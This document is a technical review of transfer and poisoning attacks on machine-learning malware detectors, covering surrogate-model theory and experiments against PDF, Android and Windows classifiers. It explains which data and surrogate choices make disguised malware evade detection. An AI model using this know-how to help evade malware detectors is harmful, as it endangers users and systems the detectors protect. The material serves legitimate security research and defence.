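Suppose there are two features, the target's gradient is g = (3, 4), the surrogate's is ĝ = (4, 3), and ε = 1. The attacker changes the features by (0.8, 0.6), which raises the target's loss by 4.8. An attacker who knew g could have raised it by 5. If the surrogate's gradient were (4, −3) instead, the attack would still raise the surrogate's loss by 5 but would not change the target's loss.

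The length of ĝ cancels out, so the surrogate only needs to get the direction right and doesn't have to be as sensitive as the target. The best direction also depends on the limit on the attacker's changes. If the limit is on the sum of the changes, which suits malware features that are either present or absent, the best attack changes the features with the largest gradients.

### Gradient size, alignment and variance

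Demontis and colleagues derive three measures of transfer from this argument. One is the size of the target's gradient, S = ‖g‖, which determines how much damage any attack can do. The attacker cannot influence it, but the defender can through regularisation, which penalises large weights during training and tends to produce smaller gradients and a less vulnerable model. Gradient sizes can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm.

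Gradient alignment, R = (ĝ·g)/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖), is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The transferred attack achieves a fraction R of the best possible increase, so Δℓ = εSR. If the target is linear, meaning its score is a weighted sum of the features, a transferred attack must change the input 1/R times as much as an attack with perfect knowledge.

The last measure, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker redraws the surrogate's training set from the same source. It doesn't appear in the formula, which assumes a single small step. Real attacks take many steps uphill on the surrogate's loss and may stop at a local peak. If that peak exists only because of the particular samples in the surrogate's training set, the target probably won't have one in the same place. V therefore measures how much sampling error matters for a given type of surrogate.

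### Sample size and source mismatch in a simple example

We can calculate how alignment depends on the attacker's data in a simplified example, which does not come from any of these papers. Each sample x has d features. Malicious samples (y = 1) scatter around a mean μ and legitimate ones (y = −1) around −μ, so x = yμ + σz, where z is random noise of typical size 1 in each feature and σ sets its strength. (Here μ is a list of feature values, not the probability distribution it stood for earlier.) To train a model, each party averages y·x over its n samples and uses the result as the model's weights.

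Every y·x equals μ plus noise, so the weights equal μ plus noise that has shrunk to about σ/√n per feature. Over d features, this noise adds about dσ²/n to the squared length of the weights. The noise in the surrogate's weights is independent of the noise in the target's, so it adds nothing on average to their dot product, which stays at about ‖μ‖². For this kind of model and the loss above, the gradient is just the weights, with the sign reversed for malicious samples. With n_s samples for the surrogate and n_t for the target, the alignment is therefore about

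R ≈ ‖μ‖² / √((‖μ‖² + dσ²/n_s)(‖μ‖² + dσ²/n_t)).

The table uses ‖μ‖ = σ = 1, 100 features and a target trained on 500 samples. In the last row, the mean of the attacker's source also has length 1 but points 60 degrees away from the target's.

| Surrogate dataset | Alignment | Size of change needed, compared with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples, same source | 0.65 | 1.5 times |
| 500 samples, same source | 0.83 | 1.2 times |
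| 10,000 samples, same source | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| Unlimited samples, source 60 degrees away | 0.46 | 2.2 times |

In this example, 34 samples from the right source are enough to beat unlimited data from the wrong one, but 60 degrees is a severe mismatch. If the sources differ by only 10 degrees, the attacker needs about 3,200 samples from the right source to beat unlimited data from the wrong one. So an attacker choosing between a few hundred captures from a perfectly matched honeypot and a large public collection that is nearly as well matched should probably choose the collection.

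Beyond 10,000 samples from the right source, more data barely helps the attacker. The target has fit random quirks of its own 500 samples, which the attacker can't reproduce from any number of other samples. Holding some of the same samples would help. If the attacker's 100 samples all came from the target's 500, the alignment would be about 0.77 instead of 0.65.

These figures are averages. With 100 samples, the alignment in any one draw would typically differ from 0.65 by about 0.05.

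### Evasion experiments on digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues first tested the theory on 784-pixel images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones, using the true labels and sending no queries to the target. They repeated this ten times with new random splits. The experiment included a simpler and a more complex version of each of six model types: linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers (also linear), neural networks, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

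Attacks transferred between most of these models, and alignment predicted how well they transferred. Pairs with higher alignment had a higher ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under an attack with perfect knowledge. The simpler version of each model was on average the better surrogate, and its loss varied less between training sets.

They then cut the surrogate's training data to 20 per cent, or 1,180 images. Attacks designed on the simpler surrogates still caused similar error rates. This is encouraging for an attacker with a small honeypot collection, but telling an 8 from a 9 is an easy task, and a thousand examples may be enough to learn most of it. There are many more malware families than digits, so a sample of the same size would cover them less well.

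The second dataset, Drebin, has about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Demontis and colleagues used 30,000 samples to train the surrogate and target classifiers and kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million features. They let the attacker add up to 30 features to each malicious app but not remove any, since removal might break the app. They counted an attack as successful if the app passed as legitimate when the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of legitimate apps. The main findings were the same as for the digits.

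Random forests behaved differently in the two experiments. On the digits, attacks built on nearly any surrogate worked against them. One tree, for example, decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes almost every pixel slightly will cross many such thresholds. On the Android data, random forests were much more robust, because the attacker could change only a few features and most of the trees didn't depend on those features. So even with well-matched data, transfer depends on whether the attacker can make the kind of change the target is sensitive to.

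### The same argument for poisoning

For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues replace the loss on one altered sample with the total loss on a set of clean validation samples, and replace the evasion gradient with the rate at which this total changes as the attacker moves the poisoning sample. The rest of the derivation and the three measures stay the same.

The gradient is harder to compute because the poisoning sample affects the validation loss only through training. If the sample moves a little, the learning algorithm will arrive at slightly different weights, which will change the loss. To find out how the weights move, Demontis and colleagues use the fact that a trained model sits at a minimum of its training objective, where the objective's gradient with respect to the weights is zero. The weights have to move in whatever way keeps it at zero. The resulting formula is

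gradient = ∇ₓL − (∇ₓ∇_w𝓛)(∇²_w𝓛)⁻¹∇_wL,

where L is the validation loss and 𝓛 is the training objective. The matrix ∇²_w𝓛 describes the curvature of the objective, which depends on all the training data. A poisoning attacker's surrogate dataset therefore has to reproduce the way the target's training responds to a new sample, as well as the model that comes out of it.

The poisoning experiments used much smaller datasets than the evasion experiments. For the digits, Demontis and colleagues trained on 500 samples and added up to 125 poisoning samples, or 20 per cent of the final training set. The best surrogates were mostly those as complex as the target, since these had the best alignment. Low variance mattered less, and support vector machine surrogates even did better when their variance was higher. In some cases the transferred attack did more damage than one designed directly on the target,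 probably because the surrogate's smoother surface let the search find a better peak. Random forests resisted poisoning well, as did neural networks when the attack came from a simple linear surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues repeated the poisoning experiment on photographs of six famous people, where the task was to recognise the person who appeared most often. The data had 530 photographs of this person and 758 of the others, and each training set had 300 images. The main results were the same, except that simple and complex surrogates transferred about equally well on average. They suggest that the small training sets were the reason.

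### Simple and smooth surrogates

A simple model can be the best stand-in for a complicated one. In the averaging example, a surrogate's gradient has a part that it shares with the target, μ, and a part that comes from the quirks of its own sample. A flexible model can fit these quirks more closely, so more of its gradient is useless against any other model. Strong regularisation reduces the sample-specific part and also tends to remove small local peaks where an attack could get stuck. However, a simple surrogate is harder to fool, so the attacker has to make larger changes to the input.

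Smoothness also matters because the derivation assumes that the gradient stays the same along the attacker's change. If the target's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error in the linear approximation is at most βε²/2, so a transferred attack increases the loss by at least ε‖g‖R − βε²/2. For a linear model, β is zero and the formula is exact for a change of any size. *TRS* (2021) uses similar reasoning to prove upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. A defender therefore can't prevent transfer between two models just by making their gradients perpendicular. If the models aren't smooth, their decision boundaries may still run close together, and one change may cross both.

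In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied a case in which making a surrogate smoother reduces its alignment. In adversarial training, the developer alters training images to fool the model, then trains the model to classify them correctly. Researchers had noticed that training with very small alterations produces a better surrogate than ordinary training does, while training with large alterations produces a worse one. Zhang and colleagues found that small alterations made the surrogate much smoother and reduced its alignment only slightly. Larger alterations added little further smoothness but continued to reduce alignment.

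Their explanation for the loss of alignment is relevant to source mismatch. Adversarial training alters the images, so the surrogate trains on a different distribution from the original. They hypothesised that any large enough shift in the surrogate's data would lower its alignment with the target. They tested this with four common ways of modifying training data, including Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and Cutout, which hides part of each image.

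All four methods reduced alignment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and transfer usually fell too. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, attacks from an ordinary surrogate fooled one target network 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a surrogate trained with the strongest version of Cutout and 28 per cent for one trained with the strongest version of Mixup.

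When the target had also been trained with Mixup, though, a Mixup surrogate aligned with it better than an ordinary surrogate did (0.16 compared with 0.04). The match between the two training distributions mattered more than whether either was realistic. However, these shifts were artificial, and several changed the labels as well as the images. Data from two honeypots in different countries would differ in other ways.

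Zhang and colleagues also measured which properties of a surrogate went with successful transfer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation with success was between 0.59 and 0.92 for alignment and between 0.42 and 0.77 for smoothness, depending on the target and the size of the change. Smoothness mattered more for larger changes, as the error term above would suggest. The surrogate's accuracy had almost no relationship with success, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.29. This is bad news for attackers, because accuracy is the easiest of these properties to measure and alignment requires access to the target. (All the surrogates were fairly accurate, so the result doesn't mean that a very inaccurate one would do.)

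An attack can carry over even when the alignment is low. Two ordinary networks of different designs had an average alignment of only 0.14 in this study, but that is well above the 0.02 or so that is typical of random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Image classifiers also tend to have large gradients, so an attack with a seventh of the best possible effect may still fool them.

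Smoother surrogates don't always produce attacks that transfer better. Zhang and colleagues compared training methods that penalise large input gradients with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still fit the data well after a small disturbance. The gradient penalties produced smoother surrogates, but sharpness-aware minimisation usually gave better transfer on CIFAR-10. On a set of larger photographs, the gradient penalties did better. Combining the two generally worked best on both datasets.

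*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted direct attack and found no consistent relationship between that ranking and how well they served as surrogates. This would make sense if a surrogate's robustness helps transfer up to a point and then hurts it. Transfer also depends on the type of target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, found that attacks that do well against ordinary models do not always do well against defended ones.

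### Attacking many possible targets at once

An attacker doesn't have to rely on a single surrogate. The 2013 formulation by Biggio and colleagues averages an attack's success over all the targets the attacker considers possible, which suggests using many surrogates. It measures the attacker's uncertainty by the entropy of the targets' probabilities, which grows as the probability spreads over more targets.

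They don't explain how an attacker would get the probabilities. One option is to draw many training sets at random from the surrogate dataset, train a model on each, and treat every model as an equally likely target. If the attacker wants to raise the loss and the changes are small, the best attack follows the average gradient, because the average of δ·g over all the models equals δ times the average gradient. Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each model and keeps what they share.

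This gains nothing in the simple example above, where the surrogate's weights are already an average over the samples, but the gain can be large for neural networks. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the surrogate's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights and attacks the average loss of models drawn from it. Against six other CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary surrogate gave an average success rate of 43 per cent. Adding random noise to its weights raised this to 57 per cent without retraining. Fine-tuning the surrogate so that it also worked well with noisy weights raised the rate to 79 per cent, and estimating the shape of the noise from the training process raised it to 83 per cent, all without more data.

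A cautious attacker may care more about the worst case than the average. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, describe a game in which a generator alters samples to fool a classifier, while the classifier learns to label them correctly. The goal is an attack that works even against the hardest target in a whole class of models. The attacker has no access to the target but has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, much like a surrogate dataset. The attacker uses it to rule out implausible targets, since the real one presumably performs well on such data. Bose and colleagues report that they needed this step to get the most effective attacks.

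For linear classifiers, the game can be solved exactly. The best attack moves the means of the two classes towards the decision boundary, and the attacker finds the direction by training a regularised model. An attacker who wants a guarantee against all linear classifiers should design the attack on a more strongly regularised model than ordinary training would produce. This supports the advice to use simple surrogates, at least for linear targets.

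### Predicting the result of a single attack

An attacker can't tell from a high average transfer rate whether a particular file will get through. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) tested this with an attacker who knew almost everything about the targets. The surrogate and the 100 target networks had the same design, training algorithm and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights.

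Katzir and Elovici made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. An altered image fooled only 8 per cent of the targets on average, compared with 36 per cent on CIFAR-10. Success depended mostly on the original image, and very few images transferred reliably to nearly all the targets.

Katzir and Elovici then made matching attacks on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that also differed only in their starting weights. The two sets of attacks had the same outcome in 80 per cent of cases, but many of these were attacks that fooled no target. After excluding them, Katzir and Elovici found agreement in only 27 per cent of cases. They conclude that, without knowing the target's parameters, nobody can predict whether a given example will transfer, and that transfer is therefore not much of a threat from attackers who can't risk failing.

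The experiment establishes that having the target's training data isn't enough to reproduce a neural network's individual mistakes, but its conclusion about the threat is less convincing. Katzir and Elovici's method stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to defeat the attack. Demontis and colleagues push samples well past the boundary because such attacks transfer better. The attacker in this experiment can't be certain of success, but because the images differ so much, the attacker should be able to pick out the more promising ones by testing them on many surrogates. Someone who sends out thousands of malicious files can also tolerate many failures, unlike the spy or the traveller trying to fool an airport's face recognition in Katzir and Elovici's examples.

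Testing on the wrong type of model is much less informative. When Katzir and Elovici sent the altered digits to random forests, the average success rate was 74 per cent, but success against the forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with success against neural networks.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) found a similar gap between averages and single cases. It examined an attack technique that randomly resizes images while computing the surrogate's gradient. For all eight pairs of surrogate and target, resizing changed the success rate in the same direction as it changed average alignment during the attack. For individual images, the correlation between alignment and whether resizing changed the outcome averaged only 0.22. Alignment is thus better suited to comparing surrogates than to predicting the outcome for one sample.

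### Large changes, unknown features and different sources

The formula is least reliable when the changes are large and the model isn't smooth. An attacker disguising malware may have to make large changes, because the program has to keep working and its features can't be changed by tiny fractions. Biggio and colleagues also point out that it can be difficult to build a real sample with the desired feature values. In the Android experiment, each feature is either present or absent, so even the smallest possible change adds or removes a whole feature.

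The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the target's features. If the surrogate counts keywords and the target records behaviour, their gradients have different components, so the angle between them isn't defined. An attack may still transfer, because one change to a file can affect both sets of features, but the formula can't predict how well.

Finally, the derivation does not require the two training sets to come from one distribution, but Demontis and colleagues tested only sets that did. In each experiment they split a single dataset at random, so the surrogate's data differed from the target's only by sampling error. In much of the work on images, the gap is even smaller. Bose and colleagues note that earlier transfer attacks relied on surrogates trained on the same dataset as the target. High success rates in such studies are little evidence of how well an attack would work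 for someone who has to collect all the data independently.

An attacker may also be unable to detect a mismatch. A natural check is to split the surrogate dataset in half, train a model on each half, and see whether attacks transfer between the two. In the simple example, suppose the attacker has 10,000 samples from the source that is 60 degrees off. The two models would have an alignment of 0.98 with each other, so nearly every attack that worked on one would work on the other, but the alignment with the real target would be 0.45.

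## Experiments on evading malware detectors with surrogate data

In the earliest experiments on malware, researchers took the surrogate dataset from the same collection as the target's training data, which ruled out source mismatch. In a few later studies, researchers gathered the surrogate data separately, as a real attacker would have to, and the results are more mixed.

### One hundred PDF files from the right source

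In their 2013 evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They used 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware archive, and 500 harmless files from the web. They split the 1,000 files at random into a training set and a test set of 500 each, and repeated the split five times. The detectors relied on the keyword counts described earlier.

The attacker lacked only the training data and the trained parameters. The surrogate dataset contained 100 files, a fifth as many as the target's training set, and the attacker relabelled them with the target's outputs. For each split, Biggio and colleagues trained five surrogates on different random samples and averaged the results.

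The researchers let the attacker add up to 50 keywords per file but not remove any, because adding content to a PDF is easy while removing it can break the file. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed. Fixing the false-positive rate makes the detectors comparable, since a detector could otherwise look secure by flagging nearly everything. But each test set had only about 250 harmless files, of which 0.5 per cent is roughly one file, so the thresholds depended on very little data.

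An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded a linear support vector machine by adding five to ten keywords. Evading nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks took more keywords. An attacker with only the surrogate dataset was slightly less successful than one with perfect knowledge.

The simple example in the theory section suggests why 100 files were enough. In that example, an attacker using a surrogate trained on 100 samples from the right source had to change the input 1.5 times as much. At that rate, an attacker who would otherwise need ten additions would need fifteen, well within a limit of fifty.

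The experiment also favored the attacker because the 100 surrogate files came from the test set, and so from the same archive and web collection as the training files. As in the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, the two datasets differed only by sampling error. The malicious files that the attacker disguised presumably came from the test set as well, in which case the surrogate had been trained on some of them.

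### Steering towards harmless files

The attack starts with a malicious file and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. It can fail when the surrogate is a neural network, because the score may hardly change far from the decision boundary, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. It can also fail by reaching a combination of keywords that no real file has. The surrogate was trained on no examples like this, so its score is unreliable and may be quite different from the target's.

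Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known harmless files. The attacker looks for the altered file x that minimises

F(x) = f̂(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where f̂(x) is the surrogate's score, x₁ to xₙ are harmless files the attacker holds, and d(x, xᵢ) is the total difference between two files' keyword counts. The sum estimates how common harmless files are around x. The constant λ sets the weight of this term, and h determines how quickly a harmless file's influence fades with distance.

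In the PDF experiments, λ was 500, h was 10, and the sum included at most the 50 nearest harmless files. With 50 files in the sum, a harmless file identical to x lowers F by 10, one that differs by 10 keywords lowers it by 3.7, and one that differs by 50 keywords lowers it by less than 0.1.

The density term made attacks on linear support vector machines less successful, because the original attack already worked and the term made the attacker take a less direct path. It helped against nonlinear models, though. Neural networks had resisted the original attack mostly because their scores were so flat, and the density term let the attacker make progress on both the target and the surrogate.

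The density term uses the attacker's harmless files without a classifier in between. If those files differ from the company's, the attacker will therefore steer towards the wrong kind of file, even if the malicious files match well.

### An independent surrogate dataset for PDFRATE

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFRATE, a malware detector that anyone could use online. PDFRATE was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the percentage of trees that classified it as malicious. The model they attacked was trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files from the Contagio archive. PDFRATE's developers had published a list of these files, so Šrndić and Laskov could compare an attacker who had the training data with one who didn't.

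Šrndić and Laskov named their scenarios after what the attacker knows well: the features (F), the training data (T) and the classification algorithm (C). They studied only the four combinations that include F. In scenario F the attacker knows only the features, in FT also the data, in FC also the algorithm, and in FTC all three. The attacker's local model was a random forest with PDFRATE's settings if the attacker knew the algorithm, and a support vector machine otherwise.

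Even in these scenarios, the attacker didn't know all the features. PDFRATE had 202 features, of which its developers had described 135. The attacker could change 68 of them, and 33 of those could only be increased. Many features also depended on one another, so the finished file only roughly matched the attacker's plan. For example, adding content makes a file larger, which changes the relative position of everything in it.

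For scenarios F and FC, Šrndić and Laskov built a surrogate dataset of the same size and composition as the original. The malicious files were a random sample of those submitted to VirusTotal between 5 and 22 March 2012. The harmless files came from Google searches for PDFs published between 2007 and 2012. Šrndić and Laskov removed four files that also appeared in the original training data, so the two datasets did not overlap.

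The two datasets were very different. A support vector machine trained on the original data classified 98.5 per cent of the surrogate files correctly, but one trained on the surrogate data classified only 61 per cent of the original files correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The surrogate model classified more than a quarter of a random sample of unaltered malicious files as harmless. If the share among all such files was between a quarter and a half, the model's accuracy of 61 per cent implies that it also misclassified between 28 and 53 per cent of the harmless files as malicious.

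One possible reason for the asymmetry is that the surrogate's malicious files all came from the same 18 days. A few campaigns may have dominated them, and a model could then separate the classes by recognising those campaigns. The original data may have been more varied, so a model trained on it would have had to learn more general rules. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), which did not test any attacks, found a related problem with Windows files. Models trained without a collection called ERMDS did much worse on it, while adding ERMDS to the training data made models worse on SOREL-20M.

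An attacker in scenario F could not have noticed the problem, because the surrogate model was 99.5 per cent accurate on held-out files from its own dataset, slightly better than the 98.7 per cent for the model trained on the original data.

### Actual and expected scores

Šrndić and Laskov disguised 100 malicious files taken from PDFRATE's own training data, a choice that should have made evasion harder. PDFRATE had given all but three of them a score of 100 per cent. Šrndić and Laskov prepared everything offline and submitted only the finished files. A separate analysis service confirmed that the files were still malicious.

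The experiments used two kinds of attack. In the mimicry attack, the attacker changes the malicious file's feature values to match those of a harmless file wherever possible. The attacker does this with 30 harmless files and submits the version that gets the lowest score from the local model. The other was the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues, including the density term. It doesn't work on a random forest, which has no useful gradient.

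| Scenario | Attacker's data | Local model | Median score after mimicry | Median score after gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Surrogate | Support vector machine | 42% | 34% |
| FC | Surrogate | Random forest | 37% | – |
| FT | Original | Support vector machine | above 29% | 29% |
| FTC | Original | Random forest | 28% | – |

Even the worst-informed attacker reduced the median score from 100 to 42 per cent. Using the original data instead of surrogate data lowered the median by a further 5 points in the gradient attack and 9 points in the mimicry attack with a random forest. These gains are small given how poorly the surrogate model did on the original files.

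Whether the differences in scores matter depends on the threshold at which a user of PDFRATE would block a file, which its developers didn't specify. With a threshold of 50 per cent, at least three quarters of the files would have got through in every case except mimicry in scenario F. With a threshold of 30 per cent, most files from the gradient attack would have been blocked if the attacker had used surrogate data, but most would have got through with the original data. A threshold this low would presumably also block more harmless files. The study used just one surrogate dataset, so we don't know how much the scores would vary with a different one.

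The original data made a bigger difference to how well the attacker could predict the result. In scenario FC, the finished files had a median score of about 18 per cent on the local random forest but 37 per cent on PDFRATE. In scenario FTC, the medians were 29 per cent on the local model and 28 per cent on PDFRATE, even though the local model lacked a third of PDFRATE's features.

Part of the overconfidence in FC probably comes from how the attacker picked the files. Choosing the best of 30 versions favours those that the local model happens to underrate. If the target doesn't share the local model's errors, the advantage disappears when the attacker submits the file. With the original data and the right algorithm, the two models made similar errors, so the versions that looked best locally also worked better against the target.

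An attacker who had the training data but not the algorithm couldn't reliably predict the results of an attack. In scenario FT, as in F, the gradient attack moved all 100 files well into the region that the local support vector machine classified as harmless. An attacker relying on that model would have expected every file to evade detection, but a median of 29 per cent of PDFRATE's trees still classified the files as malicious.

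### Why a poor surrogate still worked

Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features matters most, and that an attacker can make up for not having the data or the algorithm by using other sources. Their results support the second claim for this detector but can't establish the first, because the attacker knew most of the features in every scenario. Šrndić and Laskov left the case of an attacker who knows little about the features to future work.

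The number of changes may explain the attacks' success as much as the attacker's knowledge does. The gradient attack altered about 45 features in almost every file, and the mimicry attack tried to replace every value it could. An attacker who can change this much doesn't need to know exactly where the target's decision boundary is. The surrogate's gradients only have to point roughly towards harmless files. They can do this, and so be reasonably aligned with the target's gradients, even if the surrogate puts the boundary in the wrong place. This would fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a surrogate's accuracy has little to do with how well its attacks transfer.

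Another of Šrndić and Laskov's experiments supports this. PDFRATE's developers had considered an attack that gives the most important features random values typical of harmless files. On paper, this attack greatly reduced the detector's accuracy. When Šrndić and Laskov tried it on real files, targeting the ten most important features, it had little effect. The attacker knew which features mattered but could change only five of the ten, and changing those disturbed other features.

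*Android HIV* (2018) tested two sets of changes to apps against the Drebin malware detector, keeping the attacker's knowledge of the features the same. When the attacker could change only 104 features that record an app's permissions, 91 per cent of the altered apps evaded the substitute model but only 9 per cent evaded Drebin. With a larger group of features, the figures were 97.7 and 74 per cent. Both attacks worked well on the substitute, so the attacker could not have told from those results that the first would usually fail against Drebin.

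Attacks can also transfer between detectors that use different features. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports high transfer between a decision-tree model that used about 2,350 computed features of Windows programs and a neural network that read their raw bytes. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found weaker transfer in a similar comparison. Its attack reduced the detection rate of a random forest with computed features from 60 to 46 per cent, but did not fully carry over to the other detectors. The two studies altered files by different methods, and some alterations affect more kinds of features than others.

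Knowing the target's exact features is therefore not always necessary. The next experiment suggests that it is not always sufficient either.

### Windows detectors trained on different collections

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, trained the MalConv neural network on different collections of Windows programs. MalConv reads up to two megabytes of a file's raw bytes, so its features are not secret. They trained one model on EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million files and the predecessor of EMBER2024, and another on 12.5 million files that the security company FireEye had gathered from VirusTotal, from a commercial supplier and from its own records.

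They designed attacks on each of these models and tried them on the other. At most two of 400 files evaded the target in any experiment, even though the attacker had the same features and architecture as the target and, with EMBER, 900,000 training files. Earlier attacks on PDFRATE had succeeded with a much smaller surrogate dataset and a different type of model from the target's.

This result was also partly due to the attack itself, which computed the gradient once and made all its changes in a single step. That is a poor way to attack a complicated model. Even with full access, its best success rate was 33 per cent on the EMBER model and 71 per cent on the FireEye model. Suciu and colleagues left stronger attacks to future work. They also didn't test transfer between two models trained on samples from the same collection, which would have separated the effect of the data from that of the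 attack.

A small dataset can mislead an attacker about which attacks work. Suciu and colleagues trained a third model on 8,598 files from the FireEye collection. It classified 73 per cent of FireEye's test files correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the model trained on the full collection. The gradient attack evaded the small model at most 2 per cent of the time but worked on 71 per cent of files against the full model, so an attacker who tested it only on the small model would have wrongly dismissed it. A simpler attack, which reused content from harmless files, worked better on the small model, succeeding up to 9 per cent of the time compared with only 1 per cent on the full one.

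More recent Windows studies have rarely drawn the target's and surrogate's training data from separate sources. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021) trained the target on the roughly 600,000 labelled samples in EMBER's training set and the surrogate on the 200,000 in its test set. This realistically gives the attacker less data than the defender, but both datasets come from the same publisher.

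In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) gave the attacker 10 per cent of the target's training data, or about 2,200 Windows files in one experiment and 4,500 Android apps in another. They argue that information about well-known malware families and harmless software is semi-public. This is plausible, but every sample in their surrogate dataset is also in the target's training set, and an attacker with a honeypot would be very unlikely to collect such a dataset.

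*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) comes closer to a test across collections. It used several programs to generate disguised malware, selected the samples that best evaded a public model trained on EMBER's 2018 edition, and also scored them with the EMBER2024 model. The older model was much easier to evade. None of the programs could evade more advanced detectors within reasonable limits on time and file size. An attacker who used the 2018 model as a surrogate for a modern product would therefore greatly overestimate their chances of evading it. However, the newer model might be harder to fool even for someone with full access to it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of different training data.

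### A file-type classifier at Google

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) studies Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file. Gmail then passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Fooling Magika can send a malicious file to the wrong scanner, even though Magika doesn't detect malware itself.

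In their transfer experiments, Nasr and colleagues considered an attacker who trains substitute models on data similar to Magika's. They collected 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, following the published description of how Magika's developers had collected theirs. When the attacker changed ten bytes of a file, an attack designed on one substitute fooled another model 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an attacker with full access.

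The loss is much larger than in the PDF experiments of 2013, although the data were well matched. Nasr and colleagues say that the substitutes differed from the target in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. This suggests that the data sources differed little, so an attacker with data from elsewhere would probably have done worse than 35 per cent. The ten-byte limit on changes also contributed to the loss, since small errors in direction matter more when the attacker can alter so little.

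Designing one attack to fool several substitute models at once raised the success rate considerably, even with just one extra model. With enough substitutes, the attacker did almost as well as one with full access. The theory of averaging over possible targets would predict this when the models differ mainly by chance. Averaging helps less against source mismatch, because all the substitutes would share the same error.

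### Android detectors trained in different years

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, ran by far the largest of these experiments, with 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. They used 224,965 Android apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about 10 per cent of them malicious. For training, they used the apps from 2021 and 2022, and randomly split each year's apps into two halves, one for surrogates and one for targets. Pairing a 2021 surrogate with a 2022 target, or the reverse, let them measure the effect of training the two models on data from different years.

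They also tested seven types of classifier and three feature sets, which ranged from 379 to 11,912 features. The attacks could add code from harmless apps to a malicious app but could not remove anything. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only malware that every classifier recognised before the attack. This malware came from the year after the target's training data.

McFadden and colleagues' attack program, REPLICANT, learns a strategy for choosing changes to an app by trying them on the surrogate. They used it in two ways. In the first, REPLICANT altered each app until the surrogate classified it as harmless, and the attacker sent the result to the target once. In the second, REPLICANT applied its strategy to the target directly, submitting versions of the app until one was classified as harmless or it had used up 20 attempts. The target returned only "malicious" or "harmless".

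| Difference between surrogate and target, apart from the individual training samples | Success of apps prepared on the surrogate | Success of the learned strategy with up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All three | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Training the surrogate on data from a different year made no measurable difference. *Phantomware* (2026) states the usual expectation that attacks are more likely to transfer between similar models trained on similar datasets. McFadden and colleagues' results support this for models, but not for datasets one year apart. However, the apps from both years came from the same app store, and the researchers labelled them by the same rule. A surrogate trained on apps from another store, or on apps that users had reported as suspicious, might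 do worse.

The table is also a more direct test of Šrndić and Laskov's explanation than their own study. Using the wrong features reduced the success of prepared apps by 17 percentage points, and using the wrong classifier reduced it by 15, a difference within the margin of error. For the learned strategy, the wrong features reduced success by 18 points and the wrong classifier by only 9. The three feature sets overlap heavily, and one is a subset of another, so success might fall further for an attacker who knew nothing about the target's features.

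Even with everything matched, only 59 per cent of the prepared apps evaded the target. The attack stopped changing an app as soon as the surrogate accepted it. Many apps therefore probably failed because, like Katzir and Elovici's images, they were only just past the boundary.

The labelling rule also affected the results. McFadden and colleagues normally counted an app as malicious if at least two of VirusTotal's antivirus programs flagged it. When they required four, the average success of the learned strategy rose from 78.8 to 94.1 per cent. They suggest that clearer labels produced better surrogates, although the stricter rule also changed which apps they tested. They applied it to both the surrogate and the target, so we can't tell from this result what happens when the two use different rules. The rules could easily differ in practice. In the Drebin data that Demontis and colleagues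 used, for example, an app counts as malicious only if at least five of ten antivirus programs flag it.

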